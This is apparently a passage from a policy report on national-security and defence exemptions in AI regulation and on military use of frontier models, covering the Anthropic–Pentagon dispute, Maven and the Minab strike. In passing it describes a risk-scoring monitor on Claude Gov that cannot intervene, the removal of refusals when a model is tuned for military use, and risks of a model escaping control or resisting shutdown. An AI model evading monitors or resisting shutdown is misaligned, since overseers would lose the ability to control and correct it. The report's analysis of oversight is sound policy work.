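The company trains the ministry's copy of the model further on military documents and removes some of its refusals. The system built on this copy serves only defence, so the duties on systems do not apply. Whether the duties on models apply is less clear. Article 2(3) exempts "AI systems" without mentioning models, while two research exemptions in the same article name both. The Act also treats any commercial supply of a model for use in the EU as making it available on the market, and a sale to a ministry seems to qualify. On that reading, the company must still document and test the tuned copy.

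The ministry could reply that Article 2(3) protects national security powers "in any event", and that showing the AI Office how the company trained a military model would interfere with those powers. The literal wording suggests that the duties continue, but the purpose of the exemption supports the ministry, so a court would probably have to decide.

The answer is clearer if the ministry's own engineers tune the model, because they don't supply the result to anyone. Commission guidelines from July 2025 also suggest that an organisation that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Few ministries would use nearly that much to modify a frontier model.

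Once the tuned copy is running on the classified network, the Act doesn't require the ministry to supervise it, keep logs or report failures, even if the company's staff operate it for the ministry. The company still has duties for the public version, and the two copies may share a flaw. If the company learns of a dangerous failure on the classified network, it should consider it when assessing the public model. It is doubtful whether the company must report the failure, because the Act defines a serious incident as one involving an AI system, and this system is exempt. Secrecy rules might also stop the ministry from telling the company about the failure.

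If the ministry later lends the system to an ambulance service to rank emergency calls, the Act applies to it. The Act classes that use as high-risk, the category with the strictest requirements short of a ban.

A peer reviewer could ask the AI Office for its file on the public version and ask whether the Office claims any authority over the tuned copy. The Office would probably have no information about the classified system.

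### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. The convention treats national security and national defence differently.

Under Article 3(2), a government is "not required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. According to the explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024), these activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions, and any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The convention does cover ordinary police work and the civilian uses of a system that also serves national security.

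Article 3(4) of the convention excludes national defence entirely, with no conditions. Its wording comes from the organisation's founding statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit. The explanatory report adds only that international law still covers military AI. A military intelligence agency could plausibly describe the same surveillance project as national security or as defence, and calling it defence would free it from the convention's conditions.

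Babická and Giacomin argue in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that the defence exclusion goes too far. The European Convention on Human Rights, also a Council of Europe treaty, lets governments suspend some rights in wartime, which would make no sense if it didn't apply to defence. They urge governments to apply the AI convention to defence as far as possible.

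The national-security exemption also became wider during drafting. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025) cites a December 2023 draft in which the exemption covered only "essential" security interests, a word missing from the final text. The negotiating positions are confidential, as Stoyanova found when she asked for them (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), so it is hard to find out who wanted the word removed.

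The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* does not bind anyone yet, because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. In October 2026, the Dutch government database Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. The EU says it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, which has its own exemption for defence and national security.

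### The United States

The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets the main federal rules on the government's own use of AI. Agencies must manage the risks of AI that could significantly affect people, and stop using it if they can't reduce those risks adequately. The memo covers military departments as well as civilian agencies, but not AI that forms part of a "national security system". A companion memo on buying AI has the same exclusion, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

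Federal law defines a national security system mainly by its function. Systems for intelligence, weapons and commanding troops qualify, as do classified systems, while routine payroll and personnel systems generally don't. The memo would normally cover a model that helps the Pentagon sort job applications, but not one that analyses intercepted calls. The agency responsible for a system decides whether it qualifies.

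Other policies govern the excluded systems, and President Trump ordered an overhaul of those policies in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline, which fell in early September, for a policy on AI in national security systems. The memorandum said this policy should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate" and called for a classified annex, which peer reviewers presumably couldn't read.

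NSPM-11 keeps oversight inside the executive branch. Commanders and agency heads answer for how their organisations use AI. Defence and intelligence officials write the testing methods, and White House officials review them. Contracts or other safeguards must prevent any company from disabling or materially changing an AI system the military relies on unless the government approves. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during an operation, but it also removes one way for a supplier to respond if it thinks the government is misusing its model.

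The order replaced a Biden-era memorandum that, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, writes that the earlier policy sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while the new one moves testing in-house. He thinks the new policy leaves open who decides what counts as lawful use, and he wants Congress to do so. In the same article, Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry the policy out. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies get little guidance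 on protecting people's rights.

State laws regulate developers, and states have little constitutional power over federal agencies. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The California State Assembly says legislators added this exemption by amendment. A company that supplies the Pentagon must still publish its plans and cover, for example, the risk that a model escapes its control, but it can leave out harm from lawful military use. The company first decides what falls under the exemption, and the state's attorney general can challenge that decision in court. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also puts its duties on developers rather than on the agencies that use their models.

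### China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they don't cover a model that only the army uses. Laws on data and network security leave military data and networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Chinese courts can't hear lawsuits over acts of state in defence.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European model. It exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, and leaves the details to a presidential decree. If a system must be both developed and used solely for these purposes to qualify, the Act would still cover an army's use of an ordinary commercial model, and the exemption would be narrower than the EU's.

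Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI has no general exclusion for defence, but it has no penalties and few binding duties. A reviewer who looked only for exemption clauses would rank Japan above the EU, even though Japan's law requires much less.

The United Kingdom had no general AI law at the end of 2025, so its clearest exemption is in data protection law, which covers AI that handles personal data. The Data Protection Act 2018 lifts many duties where national security or defence requires it. A minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence that an exemption is required. Anyone directly affected can appeal to a tribunal, which can cancel the certificate if the minister had no reasonable grounds for issuing it.

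### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report each year on AI's opportunities and risks, and an annual dialogue where governments and others discuss how to govern AI. The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to "the non-military domain".

The limit became firmer during negotiations. A June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) applied it only to the resolution itself. By July, a draft extended it to the activities of the panel and the dialogue. The final wording does not mention intelligence or national security, so the panel could arguably study how a civilian intelligence agency uses AI, provided it could find published research on the subject.

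A separate UN General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers military AI but not civilian AI. A frontier model that both civilians and soldiers use falls partly under each resolution, and neither covers how a flaw might pass from one use to the other.

### Who decides what is exempt

The table compares these instruments. An outside check means a body that can question a decision and doesn't belong to the organisation that made it.

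| Instrument | Excluded activity | Who decides that the exemption applies | Outside check on that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI systems marketed or used only for military, defence or national security purposes | The provider or user, at first | The Commission, national authorities and courts |
| Council of Europe convention: national security | Activities that protect national security interests, if the government chooses | Each government | Other parties can discuss it; human rights courts can hear some cases |
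| Council of Europe convention: defence | All matters of national defence | Each government | The same, but with no conditions in the convention to apply |
| US federal memo M-25-21 | AI that is part of a national security system | The agency responsible for the system | Congress and its auditors, but no civilian AI regulator |
| California SB 53 | Risks from lawful federal activity | The developer, at first | State attorney general and courts |
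| New York RAISE Act | Government use, because the duties fall on developers | The scope of the law settles it | State authorities and courts, for developers only |
| China's generative AI rules | AI not offered to the public, including military AI | The Central Military Commission, for military data and networks | None through the courts for acts of state in defence |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI developed and used solely for defence or national security | The president, by decree | Courts, if a case depends on the decree |
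| Japan's AI promotion law | No general exclusion, but few binding duties | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| UK Data Protection Act | Handling of personal data where national security or defence requires an exemption | The body that holds the data, or a minister by certificate | A tribunal, if someone directly affected appeals |
| UN panel and dialogue | Military AI | The panel and the dialogue, in practice | The General Assembly, which may review their terms in its 2027–28 session |

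Many of these checks depend on someone outside government learning about the activity and having the right to complain. This is realistic when a company markets a product and wrongly calls it military, because competitors and customers can see the product. It is much less realistic for a classified system, whose existence may be secret.

### The case for exemptions and the criticism of them

The main legal argument for the EU AI Act's exemption is that the treaties leave national security to each member state. Constantino and van der Linden suspect that the Commission wanted to avoid a legal challenge on this ground. But in *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice held that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. The treaties therefore explain why the Act has an exemption, but they don't seem to require one that covers private contractors, and they don't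 prevent a member state from setting up its own independent check.

Secrecy is a stronger argument for exclusion. A regulator with detailed files on how an intelligence agency uses AI would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and its staff would need security clearance. This is a good reason to limit who sees the files, but not to restrict them to the agency itself, and some countries already regulate their agencies through separate laws. Constantino and van der Linden give the example of the Netherlands, where a 2017 law requires the intelligence services to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms, much as the AI Act would. They also ask what happens in countries whose intelligence services have a worse record. Vogiatzoglou has a similar worry, citing governments that invoked national security to avoid scrutiny over the spyware Pegasus.

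Recital 24 also argues that international law is a better framework than the AI Act for regulating lethal force. The Geneva Conventions and their protocols limit what armies may do with AI, and a 1977 protocol requires its members to check whether a new weapon is lawful. But each government does that check itself and need not publish the result. Constantino and van der Linden add that courts usually punish violations years later, if at all. The laws of war also apply mainly during armed conflict, while much intelligence work happens outside it. They may be the right law for a missile strike, but they are a poor substitute for safety testing of frontier models because they don't require anyone to test whether a model could help to make a biological weapon or resist being shut down.

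Vogiatzoglou doubts that the EU exemption will matter as much in practice as its critics fear. Security agencies often depend on commercial developers, and a developer that sells to both police and intelligence agencies would have to build a separate version to benefit from the exemption, which may not be profitable. EU data protection law also still applies when an agency uses personal data that private companies collected. Her argument is convincing for the original frontier model, which costs too much to train twice, but weaker for a tuned copy, because tuning costs much less and can change how a model behaves.

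The British tribunal shows that a government can let outsiders question an exemption without making its secrets public. But only people directly affected can appeal to it, and someone who doesn't know that an agency's AI system has used their data has no reason to.

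## Military use of frontier models and who checks it

The United States is the best-documented military user of frontier models. A lawsuit, letters from Congress and persistent trade press coverage have revealed a good deal about which models American forces run. Much less is public about how well the models work or who would notice if they failed.

### What the American military runs

The most widely available system, GenAI.mil, is a website where Pentagon staff can use commercial chatbots, mostly for office work. The Pentagon announced it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT is for document-heavy work in planning,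 policy, logistics and administration, such as filling out travel forms.

All three products have approval for Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data. ChatGPT got its approval after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Impact levels concern how securely a cloud system stores and processes data, so the approval is little evidence of whether a model gives sound advice.

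Some users find GenAI.mil limited. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's claim that 20 minutes with a private subscription to Anthropic's Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official also complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil, although the Pentagon had been training sailors to build them in July.

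The Pentagon also runs commercial frontier models on classified networks, where they support intelligence work and military operations. Some run inside the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for command and control. Maven grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone video. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, builds the system, which commanders use to combine intelligence, follow a battle and choose targets. In 2026 the Pentagon's leaders ordered staff to turn it into a permanent programme.

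Maven combines many data sources and kinds of software, including image-recognition models much older than today's chatbots. It is not itself a frontier model, so a report that "Maven" recommended a target does not show that a language model did. The Pentagon has not published a full account of what the language models in Maven do.

### Models bought, tuned or built by the state

Civilian test results become a poor guide to a military copy of a model once someone alters that copy, so an outside reviewer would want to know who last changed it.

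| Kind of model | Public evidence in the United States | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model used as supplied | The Pentagon names the products on GenAI.mil and describes their intended uses | How far the approved versions differ from the public ones |
| Model tuned for the military | Court papers describe Claude Gov, and officials mention military-tuned models from other companies | Training data, test results and which refusals the companies removed |
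| Model trained by the state | The June 2026 presidential memorandum allows agencies to develop AI themselves | Whether any agency has trained a model at frontier scale |

The best source on tuned models is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of Claude models for national security users, in March 2025 through other companies' platforms. The order also shows why agencies want special versions: when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025, it refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

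There is no public evidence that the American military has trained a frontier model from scratch. It would need a very large data centre and engineers who mostly work for private companies, and it can buy a better model sooner. The White House memorandum tells agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI where possible and to develop their own only where security or the mission rules that out. But it also asks for a plan for high-security government computing facilities, which would make it easier for the government to train its own models. Agencies must also set up exchanges for sharing models across classified networks, so a version tuned for one agency could end up in several others.

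### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

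Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits and could not see directly how the Pentagon used its models. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't intervene and Anthropic can't read the scores. Claude's training could still make it refuse some requests, but otherwise Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon to keep its promise.

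In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing how to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the same kind of clause, allowing "any lawful use", in every contract for AI services.

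Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Part of Anthropic's argument on surveillance was that AI makes it possible to collect and analyse information about Americans in ways existing law did not anticipate, so allowing "lawful" uses might permit too much. Amodei also offered to help remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems if officials preferred another supplier.

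At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier could have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential industries, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats conflict, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

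Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The same day, Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

The strongest case for the Pentagon is that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations an army can carry out. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a company can criticise the government or decline its business, but that a company keeping control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Elected governments, unlike companies, answer for wars. These are good reasons to choose another supplier, but they do not explain why a contractor with no military work should have to avoid Anthropic too.

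#### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Lin ruled in San Francisco that the designation under one of the laws was unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misapplied the law. The only written justification was a four-page memorandum, and government lawyers had since retreated from its main claim, that Anthropic could access its models after delivery.

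The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found that the Pentagon had enough grounds to see continued use of Claude as a security risk, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas stressed that the model was unpredictable and Rao called it a "fundamental black box".

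That reasoning would apply to any frontier model. In the San Francisco case, the Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models, which must include the ones that replaced it. The difference was that officials said they no longer trusted Anthropic. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now can't be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

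On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not answered by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

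Even a complete victory would not restore the two limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, and it has already chosen others. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's side of the negotiations, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had switched months earlier. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He also said depending on one company's model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

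Moving several models onto classified networks in a few months reduces that dependence, but it also gives testers more to do in less time. Under the old contract, a private company set two limits but could not check whether they were followed. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the limits come from law and Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon's own lawyers are usually the first to interpret. A civilian regulator has no role in either arrangement, so a peer reviewer who asked one about the dispute would learn little beyond what newspapers had already reported.

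### Checks inside the Pentagon

The Pentagon has an elaborate system for checking weapons. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), contains the main rules for weapons such as a drone that can pick out and attack vehicles without further instructions from an operator.

1. **Approval to develop.** Two under secretaries, for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development starts. The design must let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force.
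2. **Testing.** The military service tests the drone's hardware and software, including against an enemy who tries to fool it. For major programmes, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the one buying the weapon, approves the test plans and judges the results.
3. **Legal review.** Military lawyers check whether the weapon is lawful under the laws of war. The United States never ratified the 1977 protocol that requires such reviews, but does them as a matter of policy.
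4. **Approval to field.** Senior officials decide again before troops receive the drone. A later change to its algorithms, targets or mission requires a new review if it goes substantially beyond what they approved.
5. **Inspection.** The Pentagon's inspector general can audit the programme or investigate a failure. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry that touches on operational plans or intelligence, but Congress must be told why.
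6. **Congress.** The armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees can see classified material, question officials and cut off money.

The deputy defence secretary can waive most of the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from the review, such as systems that defend a base against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision.

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and any system that isn't a weapon. It probably doesn't cover software that reads intelligence reports and suggests a target to an officer, and the officer may then fire an ordinary guided missile that needs no senior review. A frontier model can therefore influence who is attacked without anyone applying the special rules for autonomous weapons. The laws of war, rules of engagement and ordinary software testing still apply, but they don't require the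 same senior officials to approve the model.

Confusion over terms makes this worse. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that officials and critics use "autonomous weapons" in conflicting senses and often treat quite different systems as the same. Anthropic's contract prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare", but that wording might not have stopped anyone from using Claude to draw up a list of targets for human approval.

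Everyone who carries out these checks reports to the defence secretary, the president or Congress. That gives Americans some protection, especially when a committee is determined to use its powers, but it gives a civilian AI regulator no way to learn what the testers found.

### Rule and staffing changes since 2025

The offices that carry out these checks have lost staff, leaders or both. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and many of his counterparts elsewhere. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. In February Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. In May he ordered the operational testing office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. The Pentagon then proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate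 Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The June 2026 memorandum directed agencies to give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay" and to update buying procedures within 120 days so that new models arrive faster. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. After the Anthropic dispute, suppliers will probably read the contract rule as a warning.

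Commentators disagree about the memorandum's direction. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes it as reversing several Biden-era oversight requirements. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it and an executive order from the same week as signs of greater caution from an administration that had placed relatively few limits on AI companies. The text supports both readings because it requires faster adoption as well as reliable, controllable systems. The office that would have to test those systems has half its former staff, so the requirement for faster adoption is more likely to be met than the requirement for reliability and control.

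Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum appeared. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new directive shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their own judgement, and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). The revision was due in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it.

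In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules as part of the annual defence bill. Operators would have to be able to supervise an AI system and shut it down, and the military would have to record how the system selected targets. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon, although it could help to choose nuclear targets. The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be one of the more useful provisions, because the Army had no such reports of its own before the collision near Washington. But the committee assigned testing to the office that is losing its budget, and the rules have no force unless Congress passes them.

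Responsibility for military AI has also shifted. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had created a single manager for unmanned systems by memo. In the autumn he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. By 2 December officials had set internal deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). One command with clear authority might make it easier to say who is responsible for a failure, but responsibility is hard to trace during a reorganisation.

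One example is the office that manages Maven, formerly the Chief Digital and AI Office. The Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office after Trump ordered agencies in September to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The new name doesn't indicate any advance in the technology. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office had also removed basic information about its priorities and structure from its website. The leadership page now lists only the head of the office and his deputy.

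Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven programme. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury, appointed only that summer, no longer held the job and that several other senior posts were empty. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, said that the identity of Maven's manager "isn't a minor detail". The omissions may have a harmless explanation, such as an unfinished website redesign. But foreign peer reviewers would normally start with an organisation chart, and American journalists could not get a current one in November 2026.

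### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The day before, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the Iran school strike. It had not released the results when The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related intelligence review. Members of Congress publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to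 Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

Outsiders therefore depend on leaks. The most detailed account is a September investigation by Bloomberg, which relied on officials involved in the unpublished review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarises the causes the officials gave as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. It also mentions deep cuts to the office that works to protect civilians. The headline goes further than this evidence, because the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything and the officials described AI as one cause among several.

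Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). These statements could both be true, because if the database still listed the school as a military building, Maven might have worked as designed and still recommended it. Whether that counts as a software fault depends on whether the system should have warned its users that the information was old.

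Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision. His not knowing is plausible because, according to the court order, Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its models. For the same reason, his assurance about the human decision describes how the system is supposed to work and is not evidence of what happened that morning. David Petraeus, a retired general, also said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he was not part of the investigation.

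| Claim | Basis for it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people | Several press accounts; EconoTimes also cites a UN mission that reported 157 deaths | Well supported, though counts vary |
| Outdated intelligence and images contributed | Officials who described the unpublished review to Bloomberg | Probable, but nobody outside can check the documents |
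| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg's reporting | Plausible; Palantir denies that there is evidence of a fault |
| A human approved the strike | Amodei's general statement and Petraeus's belief | Likely, but who it was and what that person checked are not public |
| A frontier model contributed to the error | Reports that Maven ran Claude | Unknown |

Human approval may have meant little at the pace of that first day. Newsweek reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners would have prepared many of those targets in advance and worked on several at once, so the time an officer had for each could have differed from that average. The published evidence does not show how long anyone spent on the school or whether the software displayed the age of its images.

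The facts needed to answer these questions probably exist. Investigators could compare Maven's logs with the intelligence file and ask the officers what appeared on their screens. If Maven ran Claude Gov, the risk scores that Anthropic could not read might also show what people had asked the model. The Pentagon controls access to all of this, and if members of Congress could not get the findings published in nine months, a visiting team of foreign regulators would be very unlikely to do better. Meanwhile, the next model update could repeat the same weakness in a different army or a civilian emergency service that had received no warning from the people who saw the model fail.

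### China

Evidence about China comes mainly from research papers, patents and procurement notices. These show what the armed forces want or are studying, but are weak evidence of what soldiers use. American officials also make claims about China, usually without publishing their sources. The June memorandum, for instance, says competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gives no example.

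The clearest case of a model tuned for military use is ChatBIT. In June 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on adapting Meta's Llama, a model whose weights anyone can download. They trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer questions and help with military decisions. Meta told Reuters, which reported on the paper that November, that its licence prohibited military use. Like Anthropic's contract limits, the licence depended on the user's cooperation, and Meta could not take the weights back. The paper does not establish that any unit used ChatBIT, and the Llama model it was built on was already well behind the frontier.

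Chinese forces have since shown more interest in domestic models. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. The state arms maker Norinco had also presented a military support vehicle at a launch event and said it ran on DeepSeek's technology. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents existed. The tenders show only that army offices wanted to buy such products, and the vehicle's launch is even weaker evidence of military use.

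There is no good public evidence that the Chinese military has trained its own frontier model. As in the United States, the leading developers are companies, and downloading a published model is much cheaper than training one. Downloading also leaves fewer traces, because an army needs no contract with the developer and has no reason to tell the developer about it.

Oversight of China's military AI is even harder to see from outside. The Central Military Commission sets the armed forces' rules, and China has published no equivalent of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. In a 2021 position paper for UN talks, China called for human control over weapons and stronger regulation of military AI. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement covers how a Chinese unit tests a language model before using it.

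Chinese military writers discuss the risks. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles for a research centre at Georgetown University and found worries about untrustworthy systems, poor data, and weak testing and standards. The writers are often academics rather than commanders, so the articles are evidence that the problems are known, but not that the army has dealt with them. They still count against the memorandum's suggestion that China hardly cares about oversight.

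### Britain

Britain publishes more of its rules than China does, but not much more about the models its forces use. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would link sensors, commanders and weapons. That September the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir and said the two would look for up to £750 million of work over five years. NATO had bought its own version of Maven a few months earlier, so British officers at its operational headquarters may use a system similar to the American one. None of these announcements names the frontier models, if any, that help British forces choose targets, and Britain has no public equivalent of the Claude Gov court papers.

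The ministry's main internal rulebook is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024. It covers AI in general rather than only weapons, so it applies to a language model used for planning, which the American directive does not cover. Each major defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess a system's risks throughout its life. Military lawyers also review new weapons under the 1977 protocol, which Britain has ratified. As written, these rules suit frontier models better than the American ones do. But the ministry does not normally publish the risk assessments or the legal reviews, so there is little evidence of whether teams follow the rules under pressure or how often anyone rejects a system.

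In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems warned that Parliament can oversee these weapons only if it has enough information about them. The Commons Defence Committee can question ministers but does not routinely see classified material. The Intelligence and Security Committee does see it, but its work covers the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence's intelligence branch. If an army headquarters used a frontier model to rank targets, it is not clear that either committee would see the model's test results.

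## Model testing run by intelligence agencies

Governments also keep secret some of the tests they run on commercial models before release. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) has had the main role in this testing since June 2026. The NSA is the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. Foreign reviewers can read the order that gave it this role, but they can't judge its testing procedures without seeing them.

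### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and a voluntary arrangement for examining the strongest models before release.

A benchmark is a set of tasks that testers give to different models to compare their scores. The order does not describe the benchmark's tasks, but a hacking benchmark might include finding software flaws, writing code to exploit them and breaking into a simulated network. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The benchmark and the threshold are both classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might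 not learn how its model did.

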